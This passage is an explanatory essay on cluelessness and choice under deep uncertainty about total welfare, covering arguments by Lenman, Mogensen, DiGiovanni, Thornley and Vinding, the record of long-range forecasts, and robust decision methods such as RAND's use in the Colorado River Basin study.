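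The rate is much harder to know for an effect on civilisation as a whole, and a small chance of a very low rate can greatly increase the effect's expected life. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.01 and a 10% chance that it is 0.0001. The two rates imply average lives of 100 and 10,000 years, so the expected life is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 years. The less likely rate contributes 1,000 of those years. Averaging the rates first would give an expected life of only about 111 years.

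Tarsney, whose main example is the survival of civilisation, found that long-term projects do well in his models if an agent simply maximises expected value. On some views about the world, though, their advantage depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For an agent that uses precise credences, shrinkage favours the well-measured option, but a small credence in very lasting effects can outweigh everything that anyone has measured, and that credence is among the hardest to test.

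### The record of long-range forecasts

Few people have tested forecasts over decades. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. An exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 against events up to 2022. Both groups had judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions secede.

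The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
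| Nuclear weapons: always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At 25 years, both groups did better than the simple rule on both topics. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did declare itself a nuclear power, and 9% to the rest. Border specialists did no better than other forecasters, and errors about borders grew over time about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear powers. So at least some precise probabilities contain information about events 25 years away.

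This is weak support for forecasts of total welfare. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of success, and the nuclear results are based on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Extending the trend, they projected that soon after 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than always answering 50%. The projection comes from a curve fitted to only three time horizons, but even a more favourable curve would leave most of the future beyond the range of useful forecasts.

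Rare disasters are a further difficulty, because we cannot tell from a single run of history which group had the better probability. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, against 18% for the others, and they scored better because it did not happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. Such a war could also outweigh everything else in a calculation of total welfare. For the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same figure, about 40%.

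Forecasters may still disagree about a probability after discussing it at length. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions) to discuss threats to humanity's survival. They had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. A donor who wants to use someone else's best guess therefore has to decide whose to use.

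### Near-term forecasts and AI systems

Forecasters have a much better record on questions that resolve within a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore extend how far ahead people forecast with a given reliability, but only from about two months to about ten.

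AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on such questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie given how much the results varied between questions. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own test.

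The Metaculus questions covered events between May and August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the platform's contests with professionals use only short-term questions, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is right about the time span. AI systems produce good short-term forecasts cheaply and in large numbers, but nobody has yet had time to score their forecasts over 25 years. A foundation could use these short-term forecasts to estimate how many nurses will leave the clinics this year, and move that effect from *r* to *m*.

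To calculate expected value, the foundation also needs to estimate how patients would fare with and without its funding for the reform, which a forecast of events alone does not provide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Forecasting experts told the blog's author that they expect gradual improvement.

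Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead someone choosing an action. Countries that reform their health ministries may later have healthier patients because capable governments both carry out reforms and run good clinics. A forecast that patients will be healthier in countries that reform would then be correct, but a reform paid for by a foreign donor might achieve little.

### Precise and imprecise agents in a simulation

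*The Learning Trap*, an essay from July 2026, compares methods of choosing by giving artificial agents problems whose answers the experimenter knows. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the essay and designed and ran its simulations for a competition on cluelessness. The person who submitted the essay reproduced the results.

The first simulation compared three agents. At each of 500 steps, an agent could choose one of ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, or a safe option worth zero. Choosing a project gave noisy feedback about its value. One agent had precise credences. The other two had imprecise credences and differed in what they did when they could not rank the options. The cautious one kept to the safe option unless some project looked beneficial on every probability distribution in its set. The other picked at random among the options it could not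 rule out.

Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 units on average and the random picker about 670, which is statistically a tie. The cautious agent earned nothing because it never tried a project, so it never received the feedback that would have narrowed its range of beliefs. The result therefore favours trying projects and learning from them over doing nothing, but it does not support precise credences over imprecise ones.

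The second simulation removed the feedback. Agents made a single choice between two actions with equal and opposite values, and had no evidence about which was better. Settling on a precise best guess did not help, because precision does not improve a guess that contains no information. Over 200,000 trials, the agent that did this averaged 0.001, the same as a coin toss and within the margin of error of zero.

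A third model compared staying in a familiar field, worth 1 unit per step, with entering an unfamiliar one. The new field was worth 2 units per step with probability *p*. Otherwise it did 50 units of damage once, and the agent then returned to the familiar field. Over 100 steps, entering is better if *p* is above 0.34. Over 500 steps, *p* only has to exceed 0.09, because the agent has more time to use what it has learned. If the agent can say only that *p* lies between 0.15 and 0.9, entering is therefore better over 500 steps, but over 100 steps the better choice depends on where in that range *p* falls.

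DiGiovanni, whose argument for cluelessness was the essay's target, replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default, because someone who cannot compare two options has no more reason to prefer inaction than anything else. He also doubted that the third model fits large-scale altruism, because learning something new about a field is easy compared with learning everything that could turn a good action into a bad one. That might take far longer, and nobody knows how many steps remain.

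His more general objection applies to any attempt to justify precise credences by their results. To say that a method does better on average, you must first decide which problems to average over and how often each kind occurs. In the first simulation, the experimenter wrote the problems, so he could draw the projects' values from a normal distribution centred on zero and give the precise agent a standard prior well suited to such problems. A donor who cites the simulation to defend a best guess about total welfare has to assume that real problems resemble the simulated ones, and DiGiovanni thinks this assumption is as hard to justify as the best guess itself.

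## The view that total welfare gives no guidance

Some philosophers accept that every consequence counts and conclude that total welfare gives an agent no reason to choose one option over another. If they are right, the foundation that is weighing bed nets, a ministry reform and a mixed plan has evidence that favours none of the three, and no better way of calculating would change that.

### Lenman's argument

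In his 2000 paper, Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he reasoned that the consequences an agent can foresee are only "a drop in the ocean", because so many actions change who is born or help to cause other actions that do. He concluded that consequentialism provides no basis for guidance, and he took this as a reason to reject it because he thought an adequate ethical theory has to guide people.

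Greaves answers that, in simple cases, unforeseeable effects do not affect the comparison of expected values, however large they are. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so an agent can have good reason to follow a strategy based on them. Both answers require that the unforeseen effects either have no strong tendency or have one that the agent can identify. Bed nets may have several such tendencies in different directions, and later versions of the argument start from cases like this.

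### The maximality rule

An agent with imprecise credences has a set of probability distributions and needs a rule for choosing with it. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. An option is permissible unless some alternative beats it in this way. If P is the set, the agent may choose *a* unless there is an available option *b* such that

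EV*ₚ*(*b*) > EV*ₚ*(*a*) for every *p* in P.

If *a* does better on some distributions and *b* on others, neither is better, and they are not equally good.

Suppose the foundation knows so little that its set includes every probability distribution over the three scenarios. The nets are best if scenario 1 is certain, the reform if scenario 2 is certain, and the mixed plan if scenario 3 is certain. No option beats another on every distribution, so the foundation may choose any of them. The rule is less permissive when the agent knows more. In the earlier example, which left out scenario 3 and gave scenario 2 a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, the foundation would have to choose the reform.

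In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) defends the rule as too plausible to dismiss yet. Its main attraction is that it does not require preferences that the agent's beliefs do not support. One fault he admits is that, with three or more options, the rule can permit one that does not have the highest expected value on any distribution. The rule he calls liberal avoids this by permitting an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one distribution. But he objects that the liberal rule cannot accommodate the common preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn problem. Under the liberal rule, whether an agent may choose one option over another can also depend on what else is available. He knows of no rule that is better overall than the one he defends.

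### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation, a pair Kollin and colleagues later used to illustrate bracketing. Granting a wish cost about $7,500 on average. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could achieve something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. A donor who considered only these direct effects would easily choose the malaria charity.

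The indirect effects are much harder to judge, and Mogensen adds evidence for Greaves's doubts about population. Studies differ on whether saving lives leads parents to have fewer children, offsetting the gain in population, and historical data link larger populations with faster innovation. Changes in population or innovation could slightly alter the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that lowering that risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, an increase in extinction risk of one in ten quadrillion would offset one saved life.

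It is hard to see what evidence could rule out such a small difference. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable donor's set of probability distributions will include at least one on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. If so, the maximality rule does not require her to prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. He expects similar results for other leading health charities. Projects that aim directly at the long-term future do not obviously avoid this problem either, because there is little evidence that they work.

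Mogensen's argument relies on intuition at a crucial point. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of which distributions belong in the set, and he accepts that he cannot prove that a donor's set must be this wide. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni goes further, arguing in a summary published in June 2026 that an impartial concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one action to another. He bases this on a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise.

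According to the normative premise, such a preference is justified only if the agent in some sense expects that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred action a higher expected value. It is not enough that the action seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb. DiGiovanni uses "expect" loosely to include rough and informal weighing, since no real agent can do the full calculation.

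According to the conceptual premise, an agent whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting its idealised self to favour either action. It should not put a single number on each action's total value or force itself into a best guess about which is better. The empirical premise is that unawareness makes everyone's understanding that coarse for every pair of actions.

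The scenarios in the foundation's table are coarse. Scenario 2, in which the reform does great good, covers an enormous number of more detailed futures. In some of them a capable ministry stops an epidemic, and in others a later government uses the ministry's records to persecute a minority. The reform's value of 20 depends on how the foundation weighs these futures, including the ones it has not thought of. If reasonable weightings gave anything from −10 to 40, the foundation could be certain that scenario 2 would occur and still not know whether the reform would do better than the nets, which are worth 4.

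DiGiovanni gives several reasons for the empirical premise. What people know puts few constraints on how they should model the possibilities they have missed. The possibilities they think of are a biased sample, perhaps because people notice the ones that interest them. People trying to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that changed their view of whether a project does good or harm, so they will probably discover more.

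Ngo objects that everyday decisions have the same gaps, and people are presumably not clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. A doctor understands much about how a treatment works and has seen it succeed in similar patients, while nobody has either kind of knowledge about total welfare. He puts the threshold for cluelessness at the point where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. This threshold is principled, but people can disagree about whether a given decision crosses it, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that the intuitions on both sides are hard to spell out.

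Others find it obvious that some actions are better for the world than others, and conclude that one of the premises must be false. DiGiovanni answers that nobody perceives total consequences directly. Confidence about them has to come from weighing them up, and they are too complex for us to put much trust in an intuition about the overall result. The intuition may also have a different source. Someone who feels certain that a drowning child should be rescued may be responding to the child's need, which is a reason to act whatever happens in later centuries.

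DiGiovanni denies that the foundation's reasons concerning total welfare, taken together, favour buying nets. He does not deny that it has reasons to buy them, including the lives they save. To answer him, a critic has to show that the reasons on one side outweigh those on the other, not just that there are some reasons on that side.

### Why weak evidence does not break the tie

A small piece of evidence, such as a forecaster's hunch, doesn't settle the choice between two options that an agent cannot compare. It would if the options were equally good, because any advantage would then make one better than the other. Slightly improving one of two incomparable options need not make it the better one, a property philosophers call insensitivity to mild sweetening.

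Suppose a manufacturer offers the foundation a discount on nets that adds 1 unit to their value in every scenario, making them worth 11, 5 and −1. The discounted nets are clearly better than the original ones, but still not better than the reform, which is worth 20 in scenario 2. The discount would have to add more than 16 units in that scenario for the nets to be better than the reform on every distribution.

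The same thing happens when the sweetening is evidence about probabilities. If the foundation starts with every possible probability distribution, the reform beats the nets only once the evidence shows that scenario 2 has a probability above 1/3, and the nets beat the reform only once it shows a probability below 1/5. Evidence that narrows the range from 0–1 to 0.05–0.95 leaves the choice as open as before.

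DiGiovanni uses this property to argue against the idea that a weak forecast is better than none. A good record on short-term questions is some evidence that people's guesses about total welfare are better than chance. But the agent must weigh this evidence against the possible biases in those guesses and the many distant effects that no short-term question covers, and DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how to do so. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how wide the agent's range of beliefs is. A forecasting record is a mild sweetening only if the evidence it provides is small relative to the agent's uncertainty, and nobody has measured the two on a common scale.

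Insensitivity to sweetening can also let a series of trades leave an agent clearly worse off. The foundation holds a contract for nets and may swap it for the reform, since it does not rank one above the other. It may then swap the reform for a contract worth 1 unit less than the original nets in every scenario, because it can't rank those two either. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent must make each choice without regard to its earlier choices. A foundation that remembers giving up the better contract can refuse the second trade. He finds the principle much less plausible than his own normative premise.

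### Thornley: some options can still be excluded

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site about the most effective ways of doing good, ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays, and EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) gathers a selection of them. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton, gave prizes to several essays but did not award the largest prize, which was for an entry that significantly changed their minds. All three had already written about cluelessness and are leading exponents of the view, so a neutral panel might have judged the essays differently.

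The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the prizewinners, accepted most of the argument but denied that its conclusion follows. In his main example, an agent has no idea whether some proposition is true, so its probability could be anything from below 0.01 to above 0.99. The agent can save 100 lives if the proposition is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Each gamble has an expected value of less than one life on some probability distributions, so neither beats the certain option on all of them. But the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles. That plan has an expected value of 50 lives on every distribution, so it beats saving one life even by the maximality rule.

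Suppose the foundation has a fourth option, D, worth 5, 11 and −5 in the three scenarios. No single option beats D on every distribution, because D does better than the nets and the mixed plan in scenario 2 and better than the reform in scenario 1. But a coin toss between the nets and the reform has expected values of 6, 12 and −4, which is 1 unit more than D in each scenario and therefore on every distribution. The foundation therefore has reason to prefer the coin toss to D.

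The result holds whenever there are finitely many options and the set of distributions includes its own endpoints and averages. If an option does not come first on any distribution, some random mixture of the others beats it on all of them. No mixture can beat an option that is the only one to come first on some distribution. Thornley proposes that it is wrong to choose the first kind of option and permissible to choose the second. On this proposal, the foundation must reject D but may choose the nets, the reform or the mixed plan.

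Mogensen had noticed a related possibility in 2019. Under a probability distribution that makes nets likely to do harm by increasing the population, Make-A-Wish would rank above nets, but family planning would presumably rank above both. If there is also an alternative that ranks above both for every other way in which nets might do harm, Make-A-Wish never comes first, and the liberal rule excludes it. Mogensen wasn't sure that these alternatives exist, because many programmes that seemed sensible turned out to have no effect or to make things worse.

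Thornley thinks agents can often recognise an option that never comes first by comparing it with close variants. For example, it seems unlikely that reflecting on one's present evidence could make a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so he concludes that the $5 donation never comes first. A reader pointed out that excluding the donation requires it to be worse than some alternative on every distribution, and Thornley has shown only that it is never better than both neighbours. It might tie with them. If a donation's value is proportional to its size, the three amounts tie on any distribution where giving an extra cent does exactly as much good as keeping it.

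Another of Clifton's doubts is that real policies can vary in so many ways that it may be impossible to tell which of them come first on some distribution. Thornley answers that extreme options are the easiest to identify, since nobody can give more than all their money, but he concedes that a fine enough division of the alternatives might exclude even these. Clifton also finds it odd to prefer the coin toss to D, because once the coin has landed, the foundation must carry out either the nets or the reform, and it prefers neither of them to D.

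Clifton still questions how much the surviving options have in their favour, since an option may come first on one distribution and be terrible on another. He would not let such weak support override an action that ordinary morality strongly recommends. Thornley can agree, because his rule concerns only reasons that come from total consequences. His result is still significant, because it shows that an agent who can randomise and accepts the maximality rule can be justified in preferring some actions to others on grounds of total welfare. Thornley suggested that clueless agents are then almost back to picking a distribution and maximising expected value on it. He later allowed that this might be an overstatement, since an agent following his rule may use different distributions at different times.

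### Vinding: preference by degrees

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) rejects the maximality rule itself as a complete account of when one option is better supported than another. He imagines an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group of beings. Under the rule, an agent may do nothing instead, because doing nothing is very slightly better at one end of the range. A tiny piece of evidence that removed this end would turn complete indecision into a strict preference, while much stronger evidence elsewhere in the range would change nothing. And if the ends of the range are vague, as defenders of imprecise credences usually accept, the point where the jump occurs is also vague.

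He argues that preferences should come in degrees. One simple measure, which he offers as an illustration, takes the range of each option's expected values across the agent's distributions. If neither option wins on all of them, the degree to which X is better than Y is

(midpoint of X − midpoint of Y) / (half-width of X + half-width of Y).

An option counts as fully better if it wins on every distribution. When every weighting of the scenarios is allowed, the foundation's options have these ranges.

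| Option | Range of expected values | Midpoint | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bed nets | −2 to 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B: ministry reform | −6 to 20 | 7 | 13 |
| C: mixed plan | 1 to 9 | 5 | 4 |

The reform is better than the nets to degree (7 − 4)/(13 + 6) = 3/19, or about 0.16. It is better than the mixed plan to degree 2/17, or about 0.12. On a scale where 1 is a full preference, these are slight preferences, but they would be enough to guide a foundation that had no other basis for choosing. When the degree is low, Vinding suggests making small or diversified commitments and working to improve the estimates.

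DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of maximality but doubts that the alternative would give verdicts about total welfare. The ends of the ranges may be so vague that nobody can say which midpoint is higher. The reform's lead over the nets disappears if the reform's value in scenario 2 is 14 instead of 20, and the nets lead if that value is below 14. Vinding replies that a graded measure leaves far fewer comparisons undecided than maximality does, and that an agent can compare its best-supported strategy with its worst-supported one, where the gap should be widest. DiGiovanni is not convinced that the gap would be wide enough.

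Clifton raised the more technical problem that consequences the agent cannot affect may reverse the ranking. Suppose that, whatever the foundation does, harvests will add 10 units of welfare in scenario 1 and remove 10 in scenario 2. The nets now have totals of 20, −6 and −2, with a midpoint of 7, while the reform has totals of 12, 10 and −6, with a midpoint of 3. The nets have gone from slightly worse than the reform to slightly better, although the difference between them in each scenario has not changed. Vinding is willing to accept this, because the comparison concerns the agent's expectations about whole outcomes, and the same background can affect those expectations differently for the two options. This position is hard to hold for total welfare, where the background includes everything else that will ever happen.

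One of the judges suggested using the midpoint of the differences instead. The reform's advantage over the nets ranges from −8 to 16, and its midpoint of 4 stays the same however the harvests turn out. But this measure can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Like Vinding's measure, it also depends only on the two most extreme values, even though Vinding objects that maximality lets a single outlying distribution block a preference.

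Vinding's criticism of maximality is more convincing than his replacement for it. He claims only that some graded measure is better than an abrupt jump, and he leaves finding the best one to further research. Another judge wondered whether degrees make sense here, since an agent who asks whether one option is at least as good as another seems to want a yes-or-no answer.

### Whether a theory has to guide to be true

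Lenman treated the lack of guidance as a reason to reject consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world, the view that nobody can know what the world outside their own mind is like. Few philosophers would infer that there is no such world, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. Similarly, famines and wars in the distant future would be bad for the people in them even if nobody today can tell which actions would prevent them.

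A critic might answer that ethics, unlike physics, is meant to tell people what to do. Philosophers who hold this view sometimes use the example of a beginner playing a chess champion. A winning series of moves exists, and the beginner is physically able to make each one, but something is wrong with telling him that he ought to win. If "ought" implies that an agent can find the right action as well as perform it, consequentialism requires something that nobody can do.

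The chess example counts against a claim about obligation, but winning can still be better than losing. Likewise, a consequentialist can say that some outcomes contain more welfare than others while admitting that nobody can be blamed for failing to bring about the best one. So total welfare could be a criterion of rightness, or at least a standard for judging outcomes. But the foundation would still lack a decision procedure, because it has to spend its money this year and even a correct goal does not help it choose if that goal does not rank its options.

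### What still guides an agent

People often suggest ignoring the argument from unawareness. They reason that if it is right, nothing the agent does is better than anything else, so the agent loses nothing by assuming it is wrong. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, another entry in the competition, takes up this response and concedes that DiGiovanni has a good point against it. He holds only that impartial concern for total welfare gives no guidance. Rules such as avoiding dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still give people reasons to act, so someone who ignores the argument may lose something by overriding those reasons for the sake of a total she has no justified view about.

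That answer works for people and organisations that care about several things. The foundation can keep its promises to the clinics it works with, report its results truthfully, and buy nets because it cares about the children who would otherwise die of malaria. It only has to give up the claim that nets are the best choice for total welfare. An agent whose sole goal was to maximise total welfare would have none of these other reasons, so the view would leave it with no basis for choosing. Some ordinary moral rules also raise the same difficulty as total welfare. An agent can tell whether it is lying, but if a rule against causing harm covers indirect harm centuries later, the agent cannot tell whether it is following the rule.

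DiGiovanni adds that people who reject his argument should work out which premise they reject, because their answer affects what they ought to do. Those who deny the normative premise because they accept bracketing will probably favour causes with near-term benefits. Those who think agents should always form a best guess about total consequences have to include strange and remote possibilities in that guess.

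The view does not support maximising a proxy for the sake of total welfare. If the foundation cannot tell whether the nets or the reform would produce more welfare overall, counting deaths averted per dollar would help only if the foundation had grounds to believe that options with better scores also tend to have better total consequences. DiGiovanni's empirical premise rules out that kind of belief. The foundation may still maximise deaths averted because it wants to prevent deaths, but it then has to defend that goal without appealing to total welfare.

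## Choosing what holds up across many possible futures

An agent without trustworthy probabilities can look for an option that does acceptably in as many scenarios as possible, rather than for the best option. Engineers and policy analysts who plan reservoirs, flood defences and energy systems have developed this approach furthest. They call an option robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. The foundation would assess each of its three options in every scenario, without estimating how likely the scenarios are.

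### Rules for choosing without a single set of probabilities

Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the option whose worst result is the least bad. In symbols, the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

min*ₛ* V(*a*, *s*).

The worst results are −2 for the nets, −6 for the ministry reform and 1 for the mixed plan, so maximin selects the mixed plan.

Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its value and the value of the best option in that scenario. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

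| Option | Regret, scenario 1 | Regret, scenario 2 | Regret, scenario 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bed nets | 0 | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| B: ministry reform | 8 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| C: mixed plan | 5 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

This rule selects the reform, which maximin ranks last. The mixed plan avoids harm but gives up 11 units if the reform would have succeeded.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting a result that is good enough. Here the agent sets a threshold and counts the scenarios in which each option reaches it. If the threshold is a total of at least zero, the mixed plan passes in all three scenarios, while the nets and the reform each pass in two.

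Hurwicz's rule combines the best and worst results, using a number α between 0 and 1 that expresses the agent's optimism:

H(*a*) = α × max*ₛ* V(*a*, *s*) + (1 − α) × min*ₛ* V(*a*, *s*).

The mixed plan ranks first if α is below about 0.39, and the reform ranks first if α is higher. The nets don't rank first at any value of α. At α = 0.5, the scores are the midpoints that Vinding's measure uses.

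Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, applies the same caution to imprecise credences. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected value on any distribution in its set P, and it chooses the action for which this figure is highest:

min*ₚ* EV*ₚ*(*a*), for *p* in P.

If P includes every distribution, the rule gives the same choice as maximin. If P is smaller, the choice depends on which distributions it includes. The next table leaves out scenario 3 and shows each option's lowest expected value for three ranges of the probability of scenario 2.

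| Probability of scenario 2 | A: bed nets | B: ministry reform | C: mixed plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.6 | B |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.4 | A |
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | C |

The maximality rule permits any of the three options in the last row, whereas maxmin expected utility ranks them. Maxmin expected utility also fits the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problem, because it favours bets with known odds.

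But the choice then depends only on the most pessimistic distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that an option can do much better than its rival under moderate assumptions and still lose because it does very slightly worse at the extreme. They raise the same objection to the version of Hurwicz's rule that uses sets of distributions.

### Robust decision making

The most developed practical method is robust decision making, from the US research organisation RAND. It grew out of arguments there in the 1980s about computer simulations of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to reach them, and sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to forecast the war in that time. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics questioned the value of that insight.

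Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND later developed a way to use models that nobody trusts to make predictions. Analysts run the model many times under different assumptions to find out when a plan would fail, instead of using it to describe a best-estimate future (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*).

The people with a stake in the decision first set out what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are unsure about. Analysts then simulate one or more proposed strategies, often including the existing plan, in hundreds or thousands of futures. They use a statistical search called scenario discovery to look for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it doesn't. The participants use these conditions to revise the strategy, and the analysts test it again.

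A revised strategy often includes signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which the agent changes course. The foundation might find that its reform fails mainly when the health minister leaves within two years and nurses' pay falls behind pay at private clinics. It could then fund the reform for one year, watch the minister and the pay scales, and move the remaining money to nets if either signpost reached its trigger.

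In ordinary decision analysis, the parties must agree on probabilities before they can rank their options. Robust decision making reverses the order, so people who expect different futures can still agree on a plan that works in all of them. If they can't find one, they at least learn which disagreement affects the choice. The foundation's board would have to discuss how secure the minister is, which is easier than judging how likely each possible future of the country is.

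### The Colorado River Basin study

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the river's main dams, and the seven US states that share the river began a study of how to meet the region's water needs over the next fifty years. The Bureau used robust decision making to look for weaknesses in the existing system and to compare remedies.

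The analysts drew possible river flows from historical records, evidence about earlier climates and climate models. They combined these with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operation, which gave 23,508 futures. They simulated the river month by month from 2012 to 2060 in each one.

The study covered water supply, hydropower, ecosystems and recreation, but it searched for failures mainly in two measures. One was whether the flow from the upper to the lower basin averaged at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) The other was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet in elevation.

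Under existing management, the system missed both targets in many futures. The lower basin was vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Similar conditions appear in the historical record, so planners had reason to take them seriously without trusting any climate model.

The participants then assembled four portfolios of possible projects, such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the previous five years of river flow, and started the next project on the list when conditions fell below set values. In futures with declining supply, the portfolio that included every project and the one that emphasised reliability left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years. They cost between $5.5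 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio with more emphasis on the environment protected the lake less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion.

The study identified projects that helped under many conditions, without choosing between reliability and cost. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, name urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective. The states and the Bureau went on to develop the options with the least regret.

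Bloom later compared these adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Continuing existing management did badly in dry futures, and carrying out every project regardless of conditions wasted money in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, but no set of triggers was best in every future, because early triggers prevented more failures but could cost more. In many plausible futures, none of the projects was enough. Bloom calculated that if a severe decline in supply is about 30% likely, the region will probably need more drastic measures, such as new water markets. Planners therefore still need a rough probability of such a decline to decide whether to prepare those measures.

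The river's planners have since had good reason to test their plans against a wide range of conditions. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) points to the unexpected severity and length of the drought. According to the Water Education Foundation (2020), conditions worse than predicted have repeatedly surprised water managers. These surprises are evidence against relying on a single forecast, but they cannot show that robust decision making produced a better plan than another method would have, because nobody can observe the same river under both plans.

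### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts with a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option stops being good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend choosing the option that produces a satisfactory outcome under the widest set of circumstances. If *u* stands for the uncertain quantity and V*₀* for the lowest acceptable value, the robustness of an action is

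the largest *h* for which V(*a*, *u*) ≥ V*₀* whenever *u* is within *h* of the estimate.

Suppose the foundation again leaves out scenario 3, requires an expected total of at least 6, and estimates the probability of scenario 2 at 0.5. The nets remain acceptable if that estimate is wrong by up to 0.17, the mixed plan by up to 0.25 and the reform by up to 0.28, so the foundation chooses the reform, which tolerates the largest error. With an estimate of 0.3, the margins would be 0.37 for the nets, 0.05 for the mixed plan and 0.08 for the reform, and the foundation would choose the nets.

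Info-gap analysis works outwards from a single estimate, so its results depend heavily on that estimate, whereas robust decision making starts with a wide range of futures and gives none of them special status. The info-gap approach is sensible when the estimate is roughly right. But an agent with almost no idea what the estimate should be has little reason to prefer options that survive small departures from it.

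### What to do when the rules disagree

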